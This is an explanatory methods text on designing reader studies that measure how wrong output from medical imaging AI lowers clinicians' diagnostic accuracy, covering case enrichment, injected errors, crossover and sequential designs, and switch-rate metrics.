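### Taking patients as they come

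To reflect practice, investigators take consecutive or randomly chosen patients with a known diagnosis, run the AI on all of them, and keep every case regardless of the output. The resulting AI error rate, gain, loss and average change apply directly to the practice that supplied the patients.

A good AI makes few errors. The PulmoFoundation trial used 658 cases, and the AI was wrong on 15. Missed cancers in screening are much rarer. If 5 women in 1,000 have cancer and the AI misses one cancer in ten, it misses one per 2,000 women. A study with 30 missed cancers would need 60,000 mammograms, and every reader would have to read them all.

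Adding extra cancers may not be enough either. In a British trial of CAD software, 50 readers read 180 mammogram cases with and without it. A third of the cases were cancers, but the software missed only about 16 of them. The trial found no significant effect on average sensitivity or specificity. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues wanted to know how often readers go wrong when the software misses a cancer. They judged 16 misses too few, so they built a new case set.

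### Adding more of the AI's own errors

To enrich a set with natural errors, investigators run the AI on a large archive of cases with known diagnoses and label each output right or wrong. They then randomly sample a large share of the cases the AI got wrong and a small share of those it got right, and record both shares. Readers see mistakes that a real system made, and the investigators can estimate the loss in accuracy with far fewer readings.

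The average over an enriched set is misleading until the investigators reweight it to match the archive's error rate. Suppose the AI is wrong on 120 of 4,000 archived cases, or 3%, and the study uses 40 of those along with 80 cases the AI got right. With AI, readers' accuracy rises by 6 percentage points on the 80 and falls by 20 points on the 40. Over all 120 cases, it falls by 2.7 points. At the archive's error rate, it would rise by 0.97 × 6 − 0.03 × 20, or 5.2 points. If the investigators also oversampled missed cancers relative to false alarms, they have to weight each type of error by its frequency in the archive before quoting a single figure for the loss.

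Alberdi and colleagues chose 60 cases, half of them cancers, from the archive that the manufacturer had used to train the software. The software had missed 20 of the 30 cancers. It had placed no marks on nine of these and had marked only the wrong places on the other 11. (The paper's abstract gives the share of cancers missed as half, but its table lists 20.)

The researchers disguised the change so that readers would treat the session as a continuation of the trial. The trial had used three sets of 60 cases, each with up to 25 cancers, so the new set also had 60 cases and only a few more cancers. It included 10 correctly marked cancers, close to the 11 to 13 in the earlier sets. The researchers also used the same software version, since an update can remove old errors and introduce new ones.

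Twenty readers from the trial read the new set with the software's marks and recalled only 52% of the women with cancer. Either the software had misled them or the cancers were very hard to see. To find out which, the team asked 19 other readers to read the same cases without the software.

| Software's output on the cancer | Cancers | Recalled with software | Recalled without software | Difference |
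|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked correctly | 10 | 81% | 90% | −9 points |
| Marked only in the wrong place | 11 | 53% | 66% | −13 points |
| No marks | 9 | 21% | 46% | −25 points |
| All cancers | 30 | 52% | 68% | −16 points |

For the 20 cancers the software missed, readers' sensitivity was about 39% with the software and 57% without it. Some of this difference may reflect differences between the two groups of readers, because the investigators could not assign readers at random. The group with the software also recalled fewer of the correctly marked cancers and raised slightly fewer false alarms, as a group more reluctant to recall patients would, although neither difference was statistically significant. On the other hand, the software group included more radiologists, 12 of 20 compared with 6 of 19.

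A search for the AI's errors also turns up cases that nobody could get right. Six experienced readers later reviewed the 30 cancers, knowing where each one was. From their ratings, Alberdi and colleagues concluded that six cancers were probably invisible on the mammograms, and the software had missed all six. Without those six, the loss on cancers the software missed shrinks from 18 points to about 15. The team excluded them after seeing the results. In a future study, experts could review the cases first, and the protocol could specify how to handle invisible disease.

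### Matching the AI's accuracy

Enrichment can make an AI look much worse than it is, so some investigators choose cases that preserve its usual accuracy. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted detection of challenging ischemic stroke on diffusion-weighted imaging*, Jeong, Ryu and colleagues (2026) did this with a commercial system that outlines fresh strokes on brain scans. They drew 250 patients from 3,986: 130 with small or very early strokes, 40 with larger ones, and 80 whose symptoms had passed without leaving a visible stroke. They adjusted the sample so that the AI's sensitivity and specificity stayed close to those in the full cohort. Some figures in the table were calculated from the reported results.

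| | Full cohort | Reader study set |
|---|---|---|
| AI sensitivity | 96.0% | 94.1% |
| AI specificity | 51.8% | 50.0% |
| Patients without a stroke | 9% | 32% |
| AI error rate, all patients | about 8% | 20% |
| Sensitivity of the original radiology reports | 98.4% | 80.1% |

The AI's sensitivity and specificity in the reader set match those in the cohort, but its error rate is more than twice as high, because it is wrong about half the patients without a stroke and the set has over three times the share of such patients. The set is also much harder for doctors. The original radiology reports had missed about 20% of its strokes, compared with fewer than 2% in the cohort. The readers' sensitivity rose from 74.6% to 90.6% with AI, but this gain was probably inflated because the AI had many more human misses to correct than it would in the hospital. Most of the five readers were trainees working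 without patients' histories.

Matching can also remove the AI errors a study needs. Small or very early strokes made up 26% of the strokes in the cohort and 76% of those in the set. If the AI misses such strokes more often than others, a set with the same mix but no matching would have contained more misses than the 10 in the final set. Ten misses are enough to preserve the AI's measured sensitivity, but too few to show how readers respond when the AI misses a stroke. Investigators who mainly want to measure how much accuracy readers lose when the AI is wrong can include as many AI-wrong cases as they need, then weight the results to reflect the AI's usual error rate.

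### Writing the errors

Natural errors are scarce, and investigators can't choose which cases they occur in. To inject errors, they take cases with known diagnoses, write a wrong output for some of them or alter the real output, and display it in the same form as the rest. They can put wrong outputs on cases that readers usually get right, where accuracy can fall the most. They can also show the same case with right advice to some readers and wrong advice to others, as in the counterbalanced design of *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*. The resulting estimate applies to real errors only as far as they resemble the injected ones.

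In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale with suggestions from what appeared to be a new AI system. The system was simulated, with a heatmap and, judging by the images listed in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a screen shown while the software "evaluates" the image. Its suggestions were correct for all 10 mammograms in an initial training set and wrong for 12 of the 40 that followed.

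| Average experience with mammograms | Radiologists | Correct when suggestion was right | Correct when suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 13 months | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| about 11 years | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop of 37 to 60 points does not measure the loss defined earlier, because the radiologists never read the mammograms without suggestions. The two columns also cover different mammograms, and the 12 with wrong suggestions may have been harder. The difference between groups is easier to interpret. All three did about equally well when the suggestion was right, but the most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions far more often.

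In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues (2026) altered the output of an AI model instead of inventing all of it. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI, then with AI, then with AI and heatmaps, at least a month apart. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the investigators moved 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category on a scale like BI-RADS without telling the radiologists. That gave 60 altered cases and 360 readings of them in each AI phase.

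In half of those readings, the recommendation appeared before the radiologist had decided. Without heatmaps, the radiologists followed the altered category in 65 of 180 (36%). These may include readings in which the radiologist would have chosen the same wrong category without the recommendation. In the other half, the radiologists gave a first answer before seeing the recommendation, and in 61 of 180 (34%) they then moved from a correct answer towards the wrong category.

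Altering real output creates two complications. First, if the model's original recommendation was wrong, moving it by one category could make it right, and some of the 70% left unaltered may also have been wrong. Investigators therefore have to compare every output with the reference standard. Second, an altered label may no longer fit the rest of the display. With heatmaps, radiologists were misled in fewer readings (32 and 31 of 180). If those heatmaps still reflected the model's original recommendation, they may have exposed the alteration in a way that the heatmap for a real error would not.

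### Choosing the cases and the errors

Which cases get a wrong output can change the result as much as how many do. Investigators might pick borderline cases because a wrong category looks believable there, but readers have less accuracy to lose on those cases. Readers have more to lose on textbook cases, though they may notice that the output looks wrong. AuntMinnieEurope's account of the Pesapane experiment describes the size of the alterations but no rule for choosing the 60 cases, so the follow rates could reflect either kind of case.

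Dratsch also worked on an experiment with more explicit rules, reported in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023). In it, 92 radiologists rated both breasts in 15 mammogram examinations that three experienced radiologists had chosen as typical of clinical work. Eight examinations had a wrong AI suggestion for one breast. The investigators balanced these errors between left and right breasts and between categories that were too high and too low. Six errors were off by one category and the other two were off by two, because the team expected large errors to be rarer in practice and feared that many of them would make radiologists distrust the system.

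These rules control the kind of error, but investigators still decide which examinations receive it. Choosing the examinations at random would remove that discretion. For example, investigators could group cases by true diagnosis and by how often other clinicians diagnose them correctly, then have a computer randomly select the same number from each group.

Size is only a rough guide to whether an error is believable. In the stroke study, 40% of the AI's false marks in the full cohort came from image distortions where tissues meet, such as the brain surface beside the skull, and these rarely misled anyone. The marks that turned a correct "no stroke" into a false alarm were mostly in places where small strokes are common and healthy tissue can look bright. Between 10% and 26% of the cases with false marks led to a false alarm, depending on the reader. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection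 of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* also includes look-alikes, such as a harmless funnel-shaped widening where an artery branches. When the AI marked false aneurysms, inexperienced readers rated 7 of 30 readings as unremarkable, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers gave that rating in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

An investigator who writes only believable errors will measure a larger loss of accuracy than the AI's usual mix of believable and absurd errors would cause. The best template for the injected errors is a list of the AI's real ones. If most of its false alarms on brain scans are obvious distortions, most of the injected false alarms should be too. When no such list exists, clinicians who aren't readers in the study can rate how believable each error is, and the investigators can report the loss separately for believable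 and unbelievable errors.

### Trust, instructions and debriefing

Readers' trust in the AI depends partly on what they see first. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the 10 correct suggestions at the start of the Dratsch experiment were meant to make the system credible. This is realistic in one respect, since doctors usually see a new system succeed before they see it fail. But it also means that the experiment measured reliance on a system that had not yet been wrong. Alberdi and colleagues' readers, by contrast, had seen the software miss cancers in the earlier trial, and their training had included typical cases in which it marked harmless tissue.

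A practice session with errors at the AI's normal rate is probably the fairest introduction to the AI. After that, each reader should see the cases in a different random order, as in the Alberdi experiment. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues showed everyone the same sequence, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a case from the effect of the cases before it.

Investigators also have to decide what to tell readers about the AI's accuracy. Jeong and colleagues told them nothing about it or about the mix of cases. If investigators quoted an accuracy of 95% but showed wrong output in 30% of cases, the quoted figure would be false, and it would account for part of the measured loss in readers' accuracy. Disclosing the 30% would make readers more wary than they are at work. A workable compromise is to say, without giving figures, that the AI makes mistakes and that the mix of cases differs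 from the clinic's.

General warnings about AI may matter less than one would expect. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues showed different groups of radiologists a video about the strengths of medical AI, its pitfalls, or both. The videos had little effect on how strongly the AI's suggestions influenced the radiologists' ratings.

Injecting errors deceives readers about where the output came from, so investigators need approval from an ethics committee and a plan to debrief readers afterwards. The debriefing should identify the false outputs and give the correct diagnoses, because a trainee who accepted a wrong category may otherwise remember it as right. If the display carried a real product's name, readers also need to know that the product did not make those errors. It's best to debrief everyone after the last reader has finished, since readers may tell colleagues who have yet to take part.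 Enriching the case set with natural errors involves no invented output, but readers may still leave with too low an opinion of the AI. Telling them its true error rate can correct this.

Before debriefing readers, investigators can ask them how often they thought the AI was wrong and whether they suspected a manipulation. Alberdi and colleagues sent a questionnaire after the readers' session with the software, and 10 of the 20 readers returned it. Four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the trial, although it had missed about twice that proportion. Five found its marks more useful than before because fewer were distracting.

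### Is a 30% error rate too artificial?

*Augmentation or erosion?* objects that 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use, and that the radiologists' answers had no consequences for patients. Other studies have used an even larger share of errors. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, describes a set of 60 mammograms with 14 AI false negatives and 14 false positives. The share can also depend on whether errors are counted by breast or by patient. In the Rezazade Mehrizi experiment, 27% of the suggestions were wrong by breast, but 8 of the 15 patients had a wrong suggestion.

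Readers who catch several AI mistakes in an hour may start to ignore the system and rely on it less than they would at work, and the study would then underestimate the loss in accuracy. Readers told Alberdi and colleagues that they may adjust to how many cancers they expect the software to miss. But they have to notice the errors first, and in these studies nobody told them the right answer after each case. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* reports that the least experienced radiologists in the Dratsch experiment rated the system's accuracy at a median of 9 out of 10 and their own skill at 2.

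Readers could rely on the AI more in a study than they would at work, because they lack patient histories and their decisions have no consequences. The high share of cases with disease can also change how they read. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used equal numbers of women with and without cancer and kept the original screening assessment of each mammogram. Investigators who have those assessments can compare how radiologists read the same images in a test and at work.

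These experiments estimate what happens when the AI is wrong, not how often it is wrong. According to AuntMinnieEurope, the Pesapane team presents its results as a controlled demonstration, not an estimate of how often bias occurs in screening. A hospital can apply such results to its own AI's error rate. If radiologists follow 36% of wrong recommendations and the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, they will follow a wrong recommendation in 1.8% of all cases. At the experiment's error rate of 30%, the figure would be 10.8%.

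This reply is correct if radiologists follow wrong advice equally often at both error rates, as the calculation assumes, but they might not. Radiologists may trust an AI more after months of correct advice than after 10 correct practice cases, and its rare errors could then mislead more of them. None of these experiments varied the error rate to test this.

Investigators could test the assumption by giving two groups of readers the same 12 AI-wrong cases, mixed with 28 AI-right cases for one group and 228 for the other. The AI would be wrong in 30% of the first group's cases and 5% of the second's. If both groups lose about the same accuracy on the 12 cases, investigators can reasonably apply an estimate from a heavily enriched set at a lower error rate. Any study with a random case order allows an easier check, which is to compare the loss on AI-wrong cases early and late in the session.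 If the loss shrinks as the errors accumulate, that would suggest that readers are learning to distrust the AI and that the study's average understates the loss in a clinic where errors are rare.

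## Choosing the reading without AI that serves as comparison

A radiologist reads an X-ray of a child's broken elbow, sees that the AI has marked nothing, and reports no fracture. Whether the AI harmed this reading depends on what she would have reported without it. Nobody can observe that, because she can read the X-ray for the first time only once. Investigators have to substitute another reading, such as her own opinion a minute earlier, her own reading a month earlier, or a colleague's reading. Each differs somewhat from the reading they want, and the difference can look like an effect of the AI.

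Some studies, including the Dratsch mammography experiment, include only readings done with AI, so they can't measure how much accuracy readers lose when the AI is wrong. They can still show whether experienced readers follow the same wrong outputs less often than trainees do, or whether one display misleads more readers than another.

### First opinion, then AI

In a sequential design, the reader records an answer, sees the AI output and answers again within minutes. Comparing the two answers shows how the AI output affects a reader who has already formed an opinion.

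Ziegner, Pape and colleagues (2025), in *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, used this design with three residents in Leipzig. The residents read 1,672 X-ray examinations of injured children, 46% of which showed a fracture. They recorded whether and where they saw a fracture, then viewed a commercial AI system's marks and judged the images again, without being able to change their first answer. After seeing the marks, they corrected a wrong diagnosis in 4.1% of readings and abandoned a correct one in 1.5%, so accuracy rose from 87.5% to 90.1%. The AI was wrong on about 13% of examinations. Even if the residents abandoned correct diagnoses only when the AI was wrong, they did so in at most about 12% of those readings.

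In a sequential study, a second look can change an answer even without AI. The residents' average confidence in the diagnoses they later changed was between 1.4 and 2.1 on a scale from 1 to 4, so a second look without AI might also have changed them. If second looks correct more errors than they create, a sequential study overstates the gain from correct AI output and understates the loss from wrong output. Investigators can check this by asking for a second look at every case but showing the AI output for only a random half.

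Readers may also be reluctant to change a diagnosis they have just made. Ziegner and colleagues concede that this may have happened with their residents, which would reduce both the corrections and the harm from AI. Barinov, Jairaj and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of Data Presentation on Physician Performance*, found results consistent with this. Three radiologists judged 500 breast ultrasound cases alone and then immediately with AI. Four weeks later, they judged 450 of the cases with the AI output on screen from the start. Their average ROC area was 0.75 alone, 0.78 when the AI came second and 0.82 when it was shown from the start. However, all three did the readings in that order, so practice may explain part of the difference. Some members of the research team also worked for the software's maker.

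Readers may also take less care over the first answer because they know that help is coming. To deter this, the FDA guidance suggests withholding the AI output for a random share of cases and letting the reader learn this only after answering. Some evidence suggests that the problem is small. *What's the Control in Studies Measuring the Effect of Computer-Aided Detection* (Obuchowski, Meziane and colleagues, 2010) compared aided readings with two kinds of unaided reading, one from just before the software's marks appeared and one from a separate session. When 19 readers searched CT scans of the colon for polyps, their per-patient sensitivity was 52.1% with the software, 48.7% just before the marks appeared and 46.6% in the separate session, so if anything they were more careful when the marks were about to appear.

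A sequential study can't detect harm that arises before the reader forms a first opinion, such as a less thorough search because the AI output is already on screen. It therefore probably underestimates the loss of accuracy for software that shows its output from the start.

### Two sessions with a washout period

In a crossover study, each reader reads the same cases with and without AI in separate sessions, separated by a washout period that lets their memory of the cases fade. In *A multicenter study of artificial intelligence-aided software*, each of 16 readers read 30 prostate MRI cases, 15 with AI and 15 without. Four weeks later, they read the same 30 cases with the two conditions swapped. This comparison captures every effect of having AI available from the start, including any change in how thoroughly readers search.

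The FDA guidance gives four weeks as the minimum gap between readings, but many investigators have used less. Haygood, Smith and Sun (2018), in *Memory bias in observer-performance literature*, reviewed 68 imaging experiments in which memory could have affected the results, and found a median gap of 14 days. They also cite tests in which readers recognised images slightly better than chance after gaps of up to a few days, and had no conscious memory of them after 50 days.

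Haygood and colleagues recommend having half the readers start with each condition, so that neither benefits more from coming second. But a reader who saw a wrong AI output in the first session may remember the wrong diagnosis when reading alone in the second. A reader who worked alone first may remember the right diagnosis and stick to it when the AI disagrees. Memory makes the loss of accuracy look smaller in both cases, so balancing the order doesn't remove this bias.

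Some investigators always put the unaided reading first so that memory of the aided reading cannot affect it. *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025) did this, with the aided reading following within the same week. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* used the opposite order. Its three radiologists read all 180 chest X-rays with marks first and without them at least two weeks later. With either fixed order, investigators cannot separate the effect of AI from a period effect, meaning any general change between the sessions, such as practice or boredom.

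Period effects can be larger than the effect of AI. In the knee X-ray experiment by Baltay and colleagues, the students' odds of a correct answer, judged by the panel's grades, were 24% lower in the second session than in the first. This drop hardly affected the comparison, because 27 students used the AI second and 24 used it first. After adjustment for the session, AI help raised the odds of a correct answer by about 19%, though this increase could be due to chance. By these figures, the AI would have appeared to lower the odds by about 10% if all the students had used it second.

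Investigators have to balance the order of readings with and without AI for the AI-wrong cases in particular. If a set contains 15 of them, simple randomisation could easily put 10 in the group that readers see with AI first. Investigators can prevent this by randomising AI-right and AI-wrong cases separately.

### Answers that change without any AI influence

Even with a perfect washout and a balanced order, a crossover overstates how often AI changes individual answers, because clinicians who read the same case twice don't always give the same answer. When the aided reading comes second, a crossover counts every change from correct to wrong as a harmful switch, including changes that would have happened without AI. When the aided reading comes first, it does the same with changes from wrong to correct.

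In this invented example, readers make 100 readings of cases that the AI gets wrong. They first read the cases without AI and get 60 readings right. The table shows what would happen if they read the same cases again a month later, either without AI or with its wrong output.

| Second reading | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right | Right at second reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 9 of 60 | 9 of 40 | 60 |
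| With wrong AI output | 21 of 60 | 5 of 40 | 44 |

In an ordinary crossover, the only second reading is the aided one, so the study would show 21 harmful switches, or 35% of the answers that began right. But 9 of these would have occurred without AI, and they would seem to be caused by the AI even if every reader ignored it. The wrong output added only 12.

Random changes don't bias the loss in accuracy, because they cancel out on average. The loss is 60 − 44, or 16 points. Of these, 12 come from the extra harmful switches and 4 from corrections that readers would have made on a second reading alone but didn't make with the wrong output in front of them. A crossover can therefore give an unbiased estimate of the loss while overstating how many people the AI misled.

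Readers' scores vary a good deal between sessions. In the Obuchowski study of colon scans, the correlation between scores with and without the software was 0.94 when readers gave both in one session, but 0.71 when they gave them in separate sessions. For chest X-rays, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.64. The higher correlations may partly reflect readers sticking to their first answer, so they don't prove that reading in a single session is free of bias.

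The remedy is an unaided repeat reading, where readers see some cases twice without AI. Barinov and colleagues did this with 50 of their 500 cases. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau-b) between a radiologist's two unaided readings ranged from 0.53 to 0.60. Without ties, 0.60 would mean that the two readings put four of every five pairs of cases in the same order of suspicion. When the AI output was on screen from the start, radiologists agreed with each other more closely than each had agreed with themselves across the two unaided readings.

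The repeat readings without AI have to include cases the AI gets wrong, because readers probably change fewer answers on easier cases, which would make the baseline too low. Adding a third reading of every case increases the number of readings by half. Alternatively, everyone can read all the cases alone in the first session, and each case in the second session can then be randomly assigned to AI or no AI, separately for each reader. This takes no more readings than a crossover. Practice affects both halves of the second session equally, readers see no AI output until they have read every case alone, and the half without AI shows how many answers change anyway. However, the estimate of the AI's effect is less precise because only half of the second readings use AI.

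Sequential studies have fewer random changes because readers give their two answers minutes apart. Some still occur, and in a study like the hoarseness one, investigators can roughly estimate the background revision rate from how often readers changed an answer that the AI agreed with.

### Random assignment to AI or no AI

Investigators can avoid repeat readings by having each reader see each case only once, randomly assigned to be with or without AI. The chest X-ray experiment that Yu and colleagues analysed mostly used this design. According to *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026), the 159 radiologists in the experiment's main group each read 15 cases in each of four conditions, with or without AI and with or without the patient's history. On average, about 15 radiologists read each X-ray with AI and about 15 others read it without.

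If each reader answers a case only once, either with or without AI, memory of the case and commitment to an earlier answer can't bias the comparison. This design estimates the average loss in accuracy on cases where the AI is wrong, but it can't show how many individual answers switched. If 60% of radiologists are right without AI and 44% with it, the 16-point loss could come from 16 harmful switches per hundred readings and no beneficial ones, or from 21 harmful and 5 beneficial ones.

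A study can also assign whole readers, so that one group always has AI and the other never does. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* suggests this for readers trained in only one of the methods. Differences in skill between the groups then add to the uncertainty about AI's effect. If readers' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between two random groups of ten has a standard error of 4.5 points from skill alone. Groups can be smaller than ten. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), which compared seeing AI output at once with seeing it after a first answer, 11 radiologists completed one version and 8 the other.

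### A colleague's opinion as comparison

In many breast screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. If an AI replaces the first radiologist, the relevant comparison is with a human first reader, whose opinion can also mislead the second. The FDA guidance accepts double reading by two clinicians as a possible control for software meant as a second reader.

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared the effects of AI and human first opinions. Four radiologists each gave the final decision on 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. For each woman, a computer randomly chose whether the radiologist saw marks from the AI or from one of five human first readers, and whether the radiologist knew which. All marks appeared as the same kind of box. Counted by breast, 80.8% of final decisions were correct after an AI first opinion and 85.0%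 after a human one. The difference was mainly due to the AI raising more false alarms.

Second readers corrected 213 of 446 wrong first opinions (48%) and overturned 68 of 1,314 right ones (5%), counting opinions from both the AI and colleagues. They were more likely to correct a wrong opinion from the AI than one from a colleague, but randomisation doesn't guarantee that this comparison is fair, because the AI and the human readers made different mistakes on different breasts. Second readers rejected 63% of the AI's false marks on large, harmless calcium deposits, but only 21% of those on benign masses. If human first readers rarely marked such deposits, the AI's errors may have been easier to spot. A stricter test would show everyone the same wrong marks, randomly labelled as coming from an AI or a colleague.

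The paper also gives correction rates of 19.1% when second readers knew the source and 13.6% when they didn't, and defines them as shares of the first reader's errors. That definition can't be right if second readers corrected 48% of errors overall, because both rates are below 48%. The rates match 84 and 60 corrections per 440 readings, so they are probably shares of all readings in a group, including the correct ones.

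In 32 readings, both the first and the second reader missed a cancer. The study included no readings without a first opinion, so we can't tell how many of those cancers the second reader would have found alone. The study can show whether an AI is a worse first reader than a colleague, but not how much a wrong opinion from either one lowers a radiologist's accuracy.

### Matching the design to the question

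| Question | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Does wrong output change an opinion the reader has already formed? | Sequential, with some second looks without AI |
| How much accuracy do readers lose on AI-wrong cases when the output is there from the start? | Crossover in balanced order, or random assignment of readings |
| How many correct answers become wrong because of the AI? | Unaided reading first, then a second reading randomly with or without AI |
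| Is wrong advice from an AI more harmful than wrong advice from a colleague? | The same wrong advice, randomly labelled as AI or human |
| Which readers follow wrong output most often? | Aided readings of the same cases are enough |

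## Counting decisions that change for better and for worse

The loss of accuracy on AI-wrong cases is a net figure, calculated by subtracting beneficial switches (from wrong to right) from harmful ones (from right to wrong). Investigators can count each kind if they have each reader's answer to each case both with and without the AI output.

### The eight-cell table

In every reading, the AI output, the reader's unaided answer and the reader's aided answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Hou and colleagues published the count for each combination in their hoarseness study. Each clinician first judged 25 patients without AI. One to two weeks later, they saw the same material with the AI's card and their own first answer, and either kept or changed that answer.

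| | Right, stayed right | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right | Wrong, stayed wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 281 | 15 | 94 | 146 | 536 |
| AI wrong | 74 | 28 | 5 | 157 | 264 |
| All | 355 | 43 | 99 | 303 | 800 |

In the table, when the AI was right, readers gained 94 correct answers and lost 15, a net gain of 79 in 536 readings, so the gain G is 14.7 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, they lost 28 and gained 5, a net loss of 23 in 264 readings, so the loss L is 8.7 points. Over all 800 readings, they gained 99 correct answers and lost 43, a net gain of 56, or 7.0 points.

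The table also limits how many wrong final answers can be attributed to the AI. Readers finished with a wrong answer in 185 of the 264 readings where the AI was wrong, but in 157 of those 185 they had already been wrong before they saw the card.

In these counts, every wrong category is equally bad. Of the net 56 correct answers gained, 27 came from patients with precancerous or malignant lesions, whose cases made up only 16% of the readings. Another study could have the same eight counts even if most of its improvement were in harmless conditions.

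### Which denominator to use

The 28 harmful switches on AI-wrong cases can produce three quite different percentages.

| Share of | Result | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| All 800 readings | 3.5% | How common this harm was in the study |
| The 264 AI-wrong readings | 10.6% | How common it was when the AI was wrong |
| The 102 AI-wrong readings that began right | 27.5% | How often readers lost a right answer when the AI was wrong |

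The first percentage, like the 0.2% reported for the PulmoFoundation trial, falls if the AI makes fewer errors, even if readers are just as easily misled. The second falls if readers do worse without AI, because they have fewer right answers to lose. The third, the harmful switch rate, avoids both problems, although readers may abandon right answers more easily on harder cases.

The denominator of the beneficial switch rate includes only the readings that were initially wrong. The rate was 39.2% (94 of 240) when the AI was right and 3.1% (5 of 162) when the AI was wrong.

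The two rates determine the loss. If b is unaided accuracy on AI-wrong cases, h the harmful switch rate and k the beneficial switch rate on those cases, then:

**L = bh − (1 − b)k**

For the hoarseness study, this gives 0.386 × 0.275 − 0.614 × 0.031 = 0.087, the 8.7-point loss found above. With the same two switch rates but an unaided accuracy of 80%, the loss would be 21 points. Two studies can therefore report very different losses even if clinicians abandoned the same share of their right answers after seeing wrong output.

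Readers sometimes abandon a correct answer for reasons other than the AI's output. They did so in 15 of the 296 readings (5.1%) where the AI agreed with their correct answer, and Hou and colleagues use this as an estimate of the background revision rate. Subtracting it from 27.5% leaves about 22 percentage points that may be due to the wrong output. The true background rate for those 102 readings could be higher than 5.1%, because agreement from the AI probably makes readers less likely to change their answers, and because the cases in the 102 readings may have been harder.

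In 24 of the 28 harmful switches, readers moved to the category on the card, which is further evidence that the card mattered. If they had picked at random among the six wrong categories, about five switches would have matched the card. But readers don't pick at random, and the AI's wrong category was probably often the most tempting alternative anyway. Hou and colleagues call for a randomised study in which some clinicians take a second look without the card.

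### Ratios and net scores

Hou and colleagues divide the number of beneficial switches (99) by the number of harmful ones (43), which gives a ratio of 2.30 (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 5.31). The ratio is easy to understand, but it depends heavily on how often the AI was wrong.

In the PulmoFoundation trial, 477 answers went from wrong to right and 32 from right to wrong, a ratio of about 15, compared with 2.3 in the hoarseness study. The trial's ratio was higher because the AI was wrong less often, in 2.3% of the pathologists' readings compared with 33% of the clinicians' readings in the hoarseness study. When the AI was wrong, the pathologists abandoned 35% of their right answers, a slightly larger share than in the hoarseness study. If the AI had been wrong in 33% of the pathologists' readings and they had switched at the same rates, their ratio would have been about 2.0.

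Calculating the ratio separately for readings where the AI was right and readings where it was wrong removes most of this problem. In the hoarseness study, clinicians made about six beneficial switches for each harmful one when the AI was right, and nearly six harmful switches for each beneficial one when it was wrong. The second ratio is based on only five beneficial switches, so it is very imprecise.

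Another summary is a net score. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025) asked 31 medical geneticists to identify genetic syndromes from 18 photographs of children, first alone and then with AI. A change from right to wrong scored −1, a change from wrong to right scored +1, and anything else scored 0. The investigators deliberately included six photographs that the AI got wrong.

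| | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI predictions only (18 geneticists) | +0.190 | −0.213 | +0.056 |
| Predictions with explanations (13 geneticists) | +0.146 | −0.205 | +0.031 |

The first column multiplied by 100 is the gain, and the second multiplied by 100 is the loss with its sign reversed. With predictions only, the geneticists gained 19 points when the AI was right and lost 21 when it was wrong. Reporting the two columns separately is more informative than reporting the overall average, which is close to zero. But each column is still a net score, so it doesn't show how many switches went in each direction.

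### Could readers tell good advice from bad?

Readers who follow the AI more often when it is right than when it is wrong are relying on it selectively. To measure this, investigators take the readings in which the reader's first answer differed from the AI's and count how often the reader then adopted the AI's answer. The hoarseness study had 429 such disagreements. Readers adopted the AI's category in 94 of the 240 cases where it was right (39.2%) and 57 of the 189 where it was wrong (30.2%).

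The odds of adopting right advice were 1.82 times the odds of adopting wrong advice (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 3.27). After adjustment for multiple comparisons, the difference was compatible with chance (P = 0.147), and Hou and colleagues conclude that there was no robust evidence of selective reliance. Readers adopted the advice in 151 of the 429 disagreements, and it was right in 94 of them, compared with about 84 expected if they had chosen 151 disagreements at random.

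Even this small advantage may not come from readers judging the AI's advice. The table below groups the disagreements by the reader's first answer. The middle row is calculated by subtraction.

| Reader's first answer | AI output | Disagreements | Adopted the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 240 | 94 (39.2%) |
| Wrong | Wrong in a different way | 87 | 33 (37.9%) |
| Right | Wrong | 102 | 24 (23.5%) |

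Readers whose first answer was wrong adopted the AI's category at almost the same rate whether it was right or wrong. Readers rejected the AI's category more often only when their own first answer was right. Perhaps they had some sense of whether their own answer was right, but little sense of whether the AI's was. The rows contain different patients, and the counts are too small to be sure.

A study with a yes-or-no question cannot make this comparison. When the reader and the AI disagree, one of them must be right, so readers who disagree with wrong advice all started with the correct answer, and those who disagree with right advice all started with the wrong one. If readers adopt wrong advice less often than right advice, they may have recognised the bad advice or been surer of their own correct answers. Asking for the reader's confidence before showing the AI output would help to separate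 these explanations.

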